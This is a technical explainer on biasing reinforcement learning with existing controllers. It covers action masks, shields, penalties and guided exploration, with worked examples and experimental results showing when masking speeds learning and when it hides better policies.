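# Biasing reinforcement learning with an existing controller: action masks, guided exploration and the risk of hiding better policies

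## What reinforcement learning does and what an existing controller can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing what happens and receiving a numerical reward. Early in training, its choices are close to random, and most of them are useless or impossible. The designers often already have a controller that does the job passably, such as a formula that holds a robot arm steady or a rule for reordering stock. Biasing reinforcement learning with an existing controller means using it to restrict or steer what the agent tries. This can let the agent skip much of the random phase, but it can also prevent it from finding behaviour that is better than anything the designers had in mind.

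### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent observes a state s, a description of its situation, and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Control engineers work on the same problem under other names. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy and a controller as the same object, and an engineer's cost as a reward with the sign reversed.

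The agent's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the shorter route has a slightly higher return.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with a corridor of three squares, s₁, s₂ and s₃ from top to bottom, with an exit beyond each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

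The value V(s) of a state is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy and γ = 0.9, the action values in the corridor are:

| State | Q for moving up | Q for moving down |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ (next to the upper exit) | 0 | 0.81 |
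| s₂ | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| s₃ (next to the lower exit) | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Each entry follows from its neighbours. Moving down from s₃ collects the reward at once. Moving down from s₂ collects nothing yet but leads to a square worth 1, which the discount reduces to 0.9. In general,

Q(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state,

which is the Bellman equation for the best policy. Once the table is right, acting well is easy: in each row, take the larger entry. Values depend on the policy, though. An agent that flips a fair coin at every square can expect only 0.17 from s₁, where the best policy gets 0.81.

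### How the learner improves

The learner is the policy in training, as distinct from any controller that existed beforehand. Policy-gradient methods adjust it directly. A neural network puts out a raw score, or logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits l into probabilities:

π(aᵢ|s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

The learner samples an action, observes the return, and adjusts its parameters to make actions with high returns more probable. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions, each with logit 1 and therefore probability 0.25. If the learner samples the first action and gets a return of 1, the gradient is +0.75 for that action's logit and −0.25 for each of the others. A step of size 1 along this gradient would raise the first action's probability from 0.25 to about 0.48.

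In that example every action gives a return of 1, so the learner has acquired a strong preference for no reason. The usual fix is to subtract the value of the state from the return. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better the action did than the policy does on average. Here the advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy doesn't change.

Large changes in an action's probability are risky even when its advantage is real, because each estimate rests on a limited batch of experience. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to limit these changes. PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If an action with a positive advantage has a probability of 0.25, the training objective gives no further reward in that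 round for raising it above 0.30. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, PPO with this limit averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random, because of a very low score on one task.

Schulman and colleagues also tried a limit based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which reached 0.74 at best. KL divergence is a number for how far one probability distribution is from another: it is zero when the two are identical, and it grows as the first puts more probability on things that the second makes unlikely. For two policies p and q in the same state,

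KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)].

Changing four equal action probabilities to one of 0.48 and three of about 0.17 gives a divergence of 0.12 from the old policy. Swapping p and q changes this to 0.11. If p ever takes an action to which q gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, which is a problem when q is a controller that always picks a single action. PPO compares the learner with its own previous version, but the same formula can measure its distance from an existing controller.

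Value-based methods estimate Q and derive the policy from it. The best-known is Q-learning. After each step it moves one entry of the table towards what the step has just shown:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is the step size. In Murphy's corridor, with all entries at 0 and η = 1, the agent wanders in the first episode until it leaves through the lower exit, and the entry for moving down from s₃ becomes 1. The second episode sets the entry for s₂ to 0.9, and the third sets that for s₁ to 0.81, so the effect of the reward spreads back one square per episode. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches. A critic learns the values, which determine which actions the actor, the policy, makes more probable.

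Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by an existing controller, because its update needs only a state, an action, the reward and the next state, regardless of who chose the action. Learning from another policy's actions is called off-policy learning. The data can come from older versions of the learner or, as Murphy points out, from the logs of a system that involves no reinforcement learning. Many actor-critic methods are also off-policy and draw their training examples from a replay buffer, which stores past steps. *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learner whose buffer also holds steps from a rule-based driving controller. PPO is an on-policy method. Its gradient estimate assumes that the learner, or a very recent version of it, chose the actions, so letting a controller choose some of them distorts the estimate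 unless the designer corrects for this.

Off-policy learning can become unstable when the values come from an approximating function rather than a table and each estimate builds on other estimates. Murphy describes a counterexample with seven states in which every reward is zero. The function can represent the correct values, which are all zero, exactly, but its parameters still grow without bound when the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

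### Why untrained exploration is slow

None of these methods can learn from a reward that the agent never reaches, so the agent has to try some actions as experiments. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with probability ε. A common alternative, Boltzmann exploration, applies the softmax to the estimated values, so that actions with similar estimates get nearly equal chances and much worse ones get almost none. If two actions have estimates of 4.9 and 5.1, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 takes the better one 95% of the time, and Boltzmann exploration (at a temperature of 1) takes it 55% of the time. If the estimates are 1 and 9, ε-greedy still takes the worse action 5% of the time, while Boltzmann exploration almost never does.

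At the start of training, however, there are no useful estimates, and both schemes amount to guessing. This is tolerable in the corridor, where an agent that starts at s₁ and chooses each move by coin flip leaves by the lower exit in one episode out of four. With 99 squares, the figure drops to one in a hundred, and the other ninety-nine episodes leave every value in the table at zero. This is the problem of sparse reward. Even where feedback is more frequent, learning takes a lot of experience. Vernade and colleagues trained an actor-critic method on Half-Cheetah, a simplified simulated robot with six joints, for about 200,000 steps before the robot ran.

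A large set of actions makes learning even harder. Huang and Ontañón used microRTS, a small strategy game, to study action masks, which remove impossible actions from the agent's options. The agent earns one reward when its worker harvests resources and another when the worker carries them home. To give an order, the agent must first pick the map square of the unit that will carry it out, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can use. A random pick therefore succeeds 2 times in 16 on a 4×4 map, but only 2 times in 576, or about 0.35%, on a 24×24 map.

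A game in their set-up lasts at most 200 steps. At those odds, an agent that picks squares uniformly at random would hit a usable unit about 25 times in a full game on the small map. On the large map it would average less than one hit, and in roughly half of all games it would never hit one. A hit also earns nothing by itself, because the agent still has to choose a sensible type of action out of six, and a direction for it, before the worker harvests anything. The task is no more intellectually demanding on the larger map, but more of the possible actions do nothing.

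### What an existing controller is

An existing controller is any rule, available before training starts, that takes a state and returns an action. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, call such rules control priors and write them as a = ψ(s). The rule can be, for example, a feedback formula or a state machine (a program that switches between fixed modes of behaviour).

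A feedback law on a robot is the classic example of an existing controller. Vernade and colleagues put one on each joint of Half-Cheetah. In its simplest setting, the motor command equals the desired joint angle minus the actual one. If the joint should be at 0.5 and is at 0.3, the command is 0.2, and it shrinks as the joint approaches the desired angle.

A warehouse might reorder an item whenever fewer than 20 boxes remain, buying enough to bring the stock back to 100. The state is the stock level and the action is the size of the order, so a stock of 15 boxes leads to an order for 85.

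The existing controller can also be a previously trained model, such as a network trained on an easier version of the task, in a simulator, or for an earlier version of the machine. Unlike the feedback law and the ordering rule, it has no formula that a person can read and check.

Controllers like these are usually competent, since people have kept using them, but they are seldom optimal. This is partly because control engineering, as Vernade and colleagues describe it, puts stability and safety first and treats optimality as a luxury. Rana and colleagues name three more specific causes: the limits of the mathematical model behind the controller, poor calibration, and variation in the task. Task variation affects the ordering rule, for example, if demand doubles every December and the threshold stays at 20.

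In Half-Cheetah, a feedback law helped little once its parameters were out of date. After training, Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. The trained policy's performance collapsed, and the version with the fixed feedback law underneath did only slightly better. The law's form was still suitable, so the robot ran properly again once an adaptive method retuned the law's response to joint speed.

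That suggests keeping the controller and tuning its numbers instead of using reinforcement learning. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reviews methods that treat a whole trial run as a single measurement of one setting's performance. Because the controller already handles the step-by-step decisions, tuning may need only tens of experiments instead of millions. But it can only find the best setting of the existing controller. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra experiments when a better policy lies outside that controller's structure, such as an ordering policy that responds to the date as well as the stock on the shelf.

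Rana and colleagues also assume that hand-written controllers are cautious and keep the robot safe. This is reasonable for a well-understood feedback law, but it may not hold for a previously trained network, or for any controller in conditions it wasn't designed for.

In the corridor of 99 squares, a controller that always moves down reaches the reward in every episode, while the coin-flipping agent reached it in one episode in a hundred. A learner that watches the controller, or copies it at first, therefore has successful episodes to learn from at the start of training.

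If the learner never tries an action, it avoids the effort of exploring that action, but it can never find out whether the action was good.

Suppose the upper exit of the three-square corridor gives a reward of 2, but the designer doesn't know this. Moving up is now the best action in every square, worth 2 from s₁, 1.8 from s₂ and 1.62 from s₃. A Q-learner whose data come only from the always-down controller learns values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for moving down, which are correct for that controller. Its entries for moving up stay at their initial zeros, so the table ranks down above up in every square. A million more episodes from the same controller would produce the same table, because Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data keep covering every action in every state.

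## Deciding what you know and how firmly to impose it

The always-down controller hides the better exit because it uses a guess about where the reward lies to limit what the learner tries. Designers can avoid this mistake by asking what each piece of their knowledge is based on before deciding how to use it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The rules of the environment make some actions impossible, and others have been proved optimal. The designer may also believe that an action is unsafe or inferior (possible but worse than some alternative). In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish masks that exclude invalid actions, masks that enforce provably optimal ones, and masks that follow a rule of thumb, such as never producing more than twice the last period's demand.

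The paint shop of a car factory has examples of most of these. Cars arrive in mixed colours, and each change of colour wastes paint and time. Before painting, the cars pass through a buffer made of several queues, called lanes. At every step the agent either stores the next car in a lane or retrieves the front car of a lane for painting. Storing a car in a full lane is impossible. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) proved in *Solving the Paint Shop Problem with Flexible Management of Multi-Lane Buffers* that retrieving a car of the current colour is optimal whenever one is at the front of a lane. Storing an arriving car behind another of the same colour also looks sensible, but they could not prove that it is optimal, so the alternatives are only believed to be inferior.

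A proof applies only to the model it was derived from. The paint-shop model counts colour changes and includes no time limit for any car. If the factory also had delivery deadlines, an urgent red car might have to go ahead of a blue one, and the proof would no longer apply.

The paint shop has no obvious unsafe actions, but driving has many, such as a lane change into the path of another car. An unsafe action may even receive the highest reward if the reward depends only on speed. Designers can reasonably forbid unsafe actions on weaker evidence than they would need to forbid inferior ones, because forbidding a safe lane change usually delays the car by a few seconds, while allowing an unsafe one can cause a crash.

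### How a belief turns into a rule

All four kinds of knowledge can end up in the same action mask, a function m(s, a) that returns 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 if it may not. The 0 is the same whatever the reason for it. Descriptions of masking often mix the reasons too. For example, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as excluding actions that are "irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe".

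For example, many earlier studies of the paint shop required the system to fill the buffer completely and then empty it completely. Real paint shops don't have to work this way. The rule was a simplification that became part of the problem's definition, so those algorithms could not retrieve a car before the buffer had filled up, just as they could not store one in a full lane.

Suppose the buffer has two lanes with two places each, and the cars arrive as three reds, a blue, three reds and a blue. A rule that the buffer must be filled and then emptied handles the cars in blocks of four, which takes at least three colour changes. (Stappert and colleagues count two, one in each block, omitting the change back to red between them.) Without the rule, the first three reds can go straight through, and the first blue can wait in one lane while the other three reds pass through the other. The two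 blues then go last, so there is only one colour change. For any n, there is a sequence of cars for which the rule causes at least n extra colour changes.

A useful test is whether the environment would reject or ignore the action. If so, the action is invalid. If the environment would carry it out and return a reward, the ban rests on a belief. The answer can be hard to find. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) give the example of building design, where checking whether a change meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. They sort state-action pairs into certified valid, certified invalid and uncertified, which at least separates pairs nobody has checked from those known to be invalid.

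### When a mask is harmless

A mask preserves the optimal value if every state the agent can reach under it keeps at least one optimal action, because a policy that takes one of these actions in each state earns that value. In the original three-square corridor, where only the lower exit gives a reward, a mask that forbids moving up meets this condition. If the upper exit is changed to give a reward of 2, the same mask leaves no optimal action in any square.

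Two masks that are harmless separately can conflict when combined. In the paint shop, it is also optimal to send an arriving car of the current colour straight through an empty lane. Sometimes the agent could either do this or retrieve a matching car from another lane. A mask that enforces the retrieval then forbids all storing, and a mask that enforces the straight-through move forbids all retrieving, so an agent subject to both has no action left. Stappert and colleagues solve this by ranking the masks, so that the lower one applies only when the higher one forbids nothing.

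Deleting redundant actions carries a similar risk. If two actions do the same thing, each makes the other unnecessary, and a carelessly written program could delete both. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) prevents this with a rule that an action can be removed only if a verified replacement remains.

Experience can also come close to proving that an action is inferior. The algorithm in *Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Tabular MDPs via Adaptive Multi-Step Bootstrap* (2021) keeps upper and lower limits on its value estimates, and drops an action only when the action's upper limit falls below the state's lower limit. For example, if an action is worth at most 0.70 and the state is worth at least 0.75, the action can't be optimal. As long as the limits are correct, the algorithm keeps every optimal action.

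*Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) sets a stricter standard by requiring that the learner still be able to find the true value of every action. A supervisor may block an action when the agent reaches a state by one route only if it allows that action when the agent reaches the same state by another. A mask that always forbids the same inferior action fails this standard. The learner can still reach the best policy, but it can't confirm from its data that the policy is the best.

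### What a harmful mask can cost

Let V*(s) be the value of a state under the best unrestricted policy, and Q*(s, a) the value of taking action a and then acting optimally without the mask. The gap in a state is what the agent gives up there by having to choose an allowed action:

g(s) = V*(s) − max Q*(s, a) over the allowed actions a

Let δ be the largest gap in any state. Now take the policy that always chooses the allowed action with the highest Q*, and let L(s) be the return it loses compared with V*(s). It loses the gap in the current state, plus whatever it loses from the next state onwards:

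L(s) = g(s) + γ × expected L(s′) ≤ δ + γ × expected L(s′)

Applying the same inequality to s′, then to the state after it, and so on gives

L(s) ≤ δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

The best masked policy is at least as good as this one, so it loses no more than δ/(1 − γ). Zhou and Mannor (2025) prove the same bound in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*.

If δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the loss can be as large as 0.02/0.01 = 2. That is small if every step's reward is between 0 and 1, because the return can then be as high as 1/(1 − γ) = 100. But if the only reward is a single 1 at the goal, no policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is useless.

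A mask can cause the full loss. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which give rewards of 1 and 0.98 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.99. Forbidding the better action reduces the return from 100 to 98. This is a worst case because the gap is at its largest at every step.

The corridor is more typical. With the upper exit paying 2 and γ = 0.9, forbidding upward moves leaves gaps of 0.38, 0.34 and 0.62 in the three squares. The bound is 0.62/0.1 = 6.2, three times the highest return that any policy can get. The actual loss from the top square is the discounted sum of the gaps on the way down:

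0.38 + 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.81 × 0.62 = 1.19

This is the difference between the 2 the agent could have had and the 0.81 it gets. In general, the loss depends on the gaps in the states the agent visits, so a large gap in a state it rarely enters adds little to the loss.

In practice nobody knows δ, because computing it requires V* and Q*, which training is supposed to find. Like the Q-learner that saw only the always-down controller, a learner that trains under the mask has no data on the forbidden actions, so it can't estimate the gaps. The bound can help you reason about which restrictions could greatly reduce return, but it can't certify a particular mask.

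A small permanent loss may still be worth accepting if the mask speeds up learning enough. Zhou and Mannor give a formula for the simplest case, a problem with a single state. Over N decisions, the total shortfall compared with always taking the best action is at most about

C√(|A| × N log N) + N × expected gap

where |A| is the number of allowed actions and C is a constant. The square-root term is the cost of learning. Cutting 100 actions to 4 makes it five times smaller. The other term is the cost of the mask, and it grows in proportion to N. With C = 1 and a gap of 0.02, the restricted agent has the lower limit on its shortfall for about the first 2.3 million decisions, and after that the unrestricted agent does. These are upper limits and not forecasts, but they show why a mask that helps early in training may be worth removing later.

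### Experiments on removing actions

In video games, designers were removing actions by intuition well before anyone tested the practice systematically. In *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) noted that all the top entrants in the Minecraft and Doom competitions had done it. When the researchers trained agents with different action sets in several games, removing actions sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

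In Doom, a first-person shooter, the smallest action set let the agent move forward and turn left, and also attack in the combat task. To go right, it had to turn left most of the way round. Larger sets added turning right, moving backward and stepping sideways, and in the harder tasks results improved as the set grew. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D platform game, every agent that could move backward learned more slowly than those that couldn't. This is plausible because an agent that moves at random keeps undoing its own steps.

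In StarCraft II, a strategy game with hundreds of basic actions, masking the unavailable ones was crucial for learning to build soldiers and helped a lot with gathering resources, but it made no difference in two other tasks. Cutting the set further, to only the necessary actions, again helped with building soldiers and gathering resources. In Atari games, restricting the 18 joystick actions to those that a game uses made no clear difference on average. In one game, Enduro, the full set did better even though its extra actions did nothing new. The restriction was therefore harmless in the sense defined above, so the difference must have come from the learning process.

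Kanervisto and colleagues also tested discretising, which replaces a continuous control such as mouse movement with a few fixed steps. With continuous control, agents learned only the simplest Doom task. Software may partly explain this, because in a toy navigation task the ranking of continuous control changed with the programming library. They advised starting with only the necessary actions, discretising the continuous ones, and adding removed actions back once the agent can learn.

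Later results also vary. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) found that the choice between full and minimal action sets in Atari can considerably change results for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Kanervisto and colleagues had used a different algorithm, PPO.

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car with eleven steering positions, from −0.5 to 0.5, and two throttle settings. In one version, a mask forbade any steering position more than 0.2 from the current one. In another, the agent chose a change of up to 0.2 instead of a position. The two versions allow almost the same manoeuvres, but the masked agent took 2.75 million steps to reach the target reward, while the agent that chose changes took 1.02 million.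 An agent with the full set of actions took 1.88 million, so how the restriction was encoded seems to have mattered more than the restriction itself.

The driving tests had no overall winner either. On straight roads, both restricted agents completed every trial, and the full-set agent completed half of them. On routes with one turn, the full-set agent succeeded in 75% of trials, the agent that chose changes in 70% and the masked agent in 25%. The full-set agent also earned the highest reward on the complete training route. With only five trials per route, the exact ranking is uncertain.

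Delavari and colleagues describe the masked steering positions as "not valid", but their agent with the full action set could choose any of the eleven positions at every step. The mask reflects a belief about good driving, and a car swerving around an obstacle might need one of the masked positions.

### Matching the mechanism to the knowledge

A hard mask suits actions that the rules forbid, because the agent has nothing to gain from trying them. It can also enforce actions that have been proved optimal, provided the real task matches the proof's assumptions. For actions that seem unsafe, a better choice is a shield, a component that uses a model of danger to block or replace them. If an action is only believed to be inferior, the agent should have a bias against it that experience can overrule.

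A restriction's firmness is partly a matter of degree. *VAM* (2026), a method tested on chess, gives a fixed penalty for an action outside the mask and ends the attempt. As the penalty grows without limit, the restriction becomes a hard mask.

There are three other ways to use an existing controller. It can choose some of the actions during training. The learner can correct the controller's output or blend it with its own. Or a KL penalty can discourage the learner from moving away from a reference policy, which may be the controller itself. Whether these limit the final policy depends on the details. For instance, if the controller's command is 0.2 and the correction can't exceed 0.1 in either direction, the final command will lie between 0.1 and 0.3, however long training lasts.

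| Mechanism | What it needs | What it saves | Does it permanently limit the final policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action mask | A verdict of allowed or forbidden for each action in each state | Trials of forbidden actions | Yes, while it stays on, but at no cost if every reachable state keeps an optimal action |
| Shield | A model of danger and a safe fallback action | Accidents, in training and afterwards | Yes, wherever the model predicts danger, rightly or wrongly |
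| Controller acts during training | A controller that can run in the environment, and a learner that can use its data | Much of the random early phase | No, if the learner eventually makes every choice and gets to try the alternatives |
| Correction or blend | A controller whose output the learner can adjust, usually a number | Learning the basic behaviour from nothing | Yes, if the correction has a cap or the controller keeps a fixed share; otherwise no |
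| KL penalty | A reference policy that gives some probability to every action the learner may need | Exploration far from behaviour that already works | Not as a ban, but a constant penalty keeps pulling the final policy towards the reference |

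## Masking actions that the rules forbid

If a lane in the paint shop's buffer is full, an agent that tries to store a car there learns only what the designer already knew. An action mask prevents such attempts by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses. Huang and Ontañón noted that descriptions of large game-playing projects usually covered the technique in a few sentences, with no explanation of why it should work with policy gradients.

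### The procedure for policy gradients

With a method such as PPO, masking works as follows:

1. The environment works out the mask m(s, a) for the current state.
2. The network produces a logit for every action, and the program replaces the logits of forbidden actions with a large negative number, such as −10⁸.
3. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Forbidden actions get zero, to within rounding, and the others again add up to 1.
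4. The agent samples an action from these probabilities.
5. The program stores the mask together with the state, the action, its probability and the reward.
6. At update time, the learner applies the stored mask to its current logits and uses the masked probabilities throughout.

Storing the mask matters because PPO goes over each batch several times after the environment has moved to a different state.

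Take the earlier example of four actions that each have a logit of 1, and suppose the third is invalid. The masked probabilities are 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. Write π′ for the masked policy. If the agent takes action j, the gradient of ln π′(aⱼ|s) with respect to the logit of an allowed action i is

1 − π′(aᵢ|s) if i = j, and −π′(aᵢ|s) otherwise.

For a forbidden action the gradient is zero. The program has overwritten that logit with a constant, so changing it would have no effect on the probabilities. If the agent samples the first action and gets a return of 1, the gradients are:

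| | First action | Second | Third (invalid) | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With the mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Masking therefore rescales the probabilities and also leaves the third action's logit unchanged, which is useful because that action may be valid in other states.

Huang and Ontañón proved that the gradient computed with masked logits is a true policy gradient. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable with respect to the learner's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations and the softmax are differentiable, so the theorem applies to the masked policy. The proof's only condition on the mask is that it depends only on the state, not on the learner's parameters, so the gradient is equally valid when the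 mask forbids the best action.

Many implementations also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. They must compute it from the masked probabilities too. On the 24×24 map of microRTS, when two of the 576 squares hold a usable unit, the entropy of the choice of square is at most ln 2 = 0.69 with the mask and ln 576 = 6.36 without it. Without the mask, the learner would get most of its bonus by making useless squares more probable.

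### The Q-learning version

A Q-learner has to choose among allowed actions only, both when it takes the highest estimate and when it explores at random. The target of its update must also leave out the actions that are forbidden in the next state:

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) over the actions with m(s′, a′) = 1

Programmers can easily forget this second mask. Suppose that each colour change in the paint shop gives a reward of −1 and that the next state has two possible actions, worth −2 and −3. Storing a car is impossible in that state, but its entry in the table still has its initial value of 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct target for the colour change is −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8. Without the mask, the maximum is the impossible action's 0, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1.

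More experience won't correct this error, because the agent never stores a car in that state and so the entry never changes. The error also spreads to earlier states through their targets. A replay buffer therefore has to keep the next state's mask along with the next state.

The example also shows that zero is not always a safe value for a forbidden action. Reboul and colleagues describe a common way to run value calculations on graphics processors, which multiplies the whole reward table by the mask and so sets forbidden entries to 0. This is harmless in their model because every reward lies between 0 and 1 and an invalid action leads to a dead end with no reward. In a task with negative rewards, the 0 would make the forbidden action look best.

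### Actions with several parts

An order in microRTS has eight parts, including the square of the acting unit, the type of action, several directions and the square to attack. On the 24×24 map, these parts have about three billion combinations, too many to give each its own logit. Huang and Ontañón instead gave each part its own softmax, which takes 1,188 logits. The probability of an order is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and each part can have its own mask.

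Separate masks for each part of an action can't express every rule, however. Suppose a player has a base, which can only produce units, and a worker, which can only move and harvest. The mask on the choice of unit allows both. The mask on the type of action has to allow producing, moving and harvesting, so the agent can still order the base to harvest. One solution is to choose the parts in sequence and compute each mask from the choices already made. Once the agent has picked the base, the next mask allows only producing.

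For simplicity, Huang and Ontañón masked only the two parts of an order that pick a square, so their agents could still give invalid orders by choosing an unsuitable action type or direction.

### Masks against penalties

The usual alternative to a mask is a penalty. The agent is free to try invalid actions, but the environment subtracts something from its reward each time. Huang and Ontañón compared the two on their harvesting task, using maps of four sizes and penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They trained each version with PPO for 500,000 steps and repeated this with four random seeds. The table gives the average return over the last ten games:

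| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

On every map, the masked agents found their first reward within 0.05% to 0.08% of the training time, or 250 to 400 steps. On the 10×10 map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 needed 1.57% of the training time, and those with a penalty of 1 needed 3.43%, about 17,000 steps. The masked agents took longer to master the task on larger maps, but their time to reach a return of 40 only roughly doubled, from 8.67% of training on the smallest map to 18.38% on the largest, which has 36 times as many squares.

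A late first reward can't fully explain why the penalties failed. On the 16×16 map, the unmasked agents found a reward after about 0.4% of training and still ended with a return of 1 or less. The penalties did teach agents to avoid invalid squares. On the 24×24 map, agents with no penalty were still picking an invalid square in 198 of 200 steps at the end of training. Those with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 had stopped doing so but had hardly learned to harvest.

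A simple calculation suggests why the largest penalty worked worst. On the 4×4 map, a random choice picks a useless square seven times out of eight. Over a game of 200 steps, a penalty of 1 takes away 175 points, while good harvesting earns about 40. An agent that explores will mostly learn that giving orders loses points. With a penalty of 0.01, the loss is only 1.75 points, and all four runs succeeded. A designer would have to find this value by trial and error, and none of the four values worked on the larger maps.

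Reboul and colleagues have a more basic objection to penalties. Whether an action is valid in a given state does not change, so a single attempt settles it. A penalty mixes this fixed fact into a reward that also varies by chance, so the learner has to average over many attempts to learn what it could have learned from one.

The microRTS experiment used one simple task, one algorithm and few seeds, but a difference between 40 and 1 is too large to be due to the choice of seeds.

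### How unmasked training suppresses valid actions

An invalid action wastes a step even without a penalty, so it does worse than a useful action and the learner makes it less probable. This would do no lasting harm if the learner kept separate probabilities for each state. But a neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so making an action less probable where it is invalid can also make it less probable where it is valid. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show that this can nearly eliminate an action in the one place where the agent needs it.

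Their example is a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" does nothing in the corridor but is the only way forward at the staircase. By the time the agent reaches the staircase, thousands of updates in the corridor may have made "descend" very unlikely everywhere.

In the analysis, each logit is a product, z(s, a) = φ(s) · w(a), where φ(s) is a list of numbers, called features, that the network uses to describe the state, and w(a) is a list of weights for the action. Suppose the features are (1, 0) in the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) at the staircase. An update that lowers the logit for descending by 1 in the corridor changes that action's weights by (−1, 0). This also lowers the logit for descending by 0.8 at the staircase, which the agent has never visited.

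Suppression occurs under two conditions:

- In every state the agent visits, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one.
- The features of the unvisited state s* overlap with those of the visited states, meaning that the product φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] is positive.

E is the average over visited states. The weight c(s) is the probability of trying the invalid action in state s, multiplied by the size of its (negative) advantage there. A state therefore counts for more if the agent often tries the action there and loses a lot by doing so.

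With a step size of η, each update lowers the action's logit at s* by η φ(s*) · E[c(s)φ(s)]. Let K be the sum of these reductions up to the agent's first visit to s*. If all n actions were equally likely at the start, the action's probability on that first visit is at most

e^(−K)/n

The action's term in the softmax has shrunk by a factor of e^(−K). The updates to the logits of all the actions in a state sum to zero and the exponential function is convex, so the total of their terms can't fall below its starting value. The action's probability has therefore shrunk by at least the same factor. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 1/43, or 0.023. If K reaches 5, the probability is at most 0.00016, so the agent would try the action at most about once in 6,400 visits to the state.

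The bound is exponential in K, although Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of updates. K is likely to grow more slowly over time, because each update's contribution is proportional to how often the agent still tries the invalid action, which falls as training goes on. The proof also assumes fixed features, while a real network keeps changing them.

The experiments still found severe suppression. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, only five to eight of which are typically valid at once. To descend, the agent needs a staircase and must have killed eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the probability of descending when it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million training steps and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it was roughly 0.5 or higher. In an 11-action corridor task from MiniHack,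 a set of small dungeon puzzles, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask.

An entropy bonus doesn't prevent this. Zabounidis and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly update the policy in states the agent hasn't visited. Even after a visit, the bonus counteracts the suppression only once the action's probability has become small.

The differences in final performance were much smaller. After a billion steps of Craftax, the mask raised the average return from 26.9 to 30.4 with the simplest of three networks, and from 43.9 to 45.6 with the most elaborate. In a reduced version of the game, masked agents with the elaborate network did slightly worse than unmasked ones, at 18.9 against 19.2. In the MiniHack corridor, masked and unmasked agents reached the same final return, but with the elaborate network the masked agents reached it after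 63% of the training steps and the unmasked agents after 84%. Unmasked agents can therefore recover from most of the suppression given enough experience, and the mask mainly saves training time.

Even these differences may overstate the benefit of removing impossible actions, because Zabounidis and colleagues also count unsafe actions as invalid. Their Craftax mask keeps the agent from walking into lava, which the game permits.

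If a designer has time to mask only some actions, the theory suggests starting with those that are rarely valid but essential, because training suppresses these actions the most before the agent first needs them.

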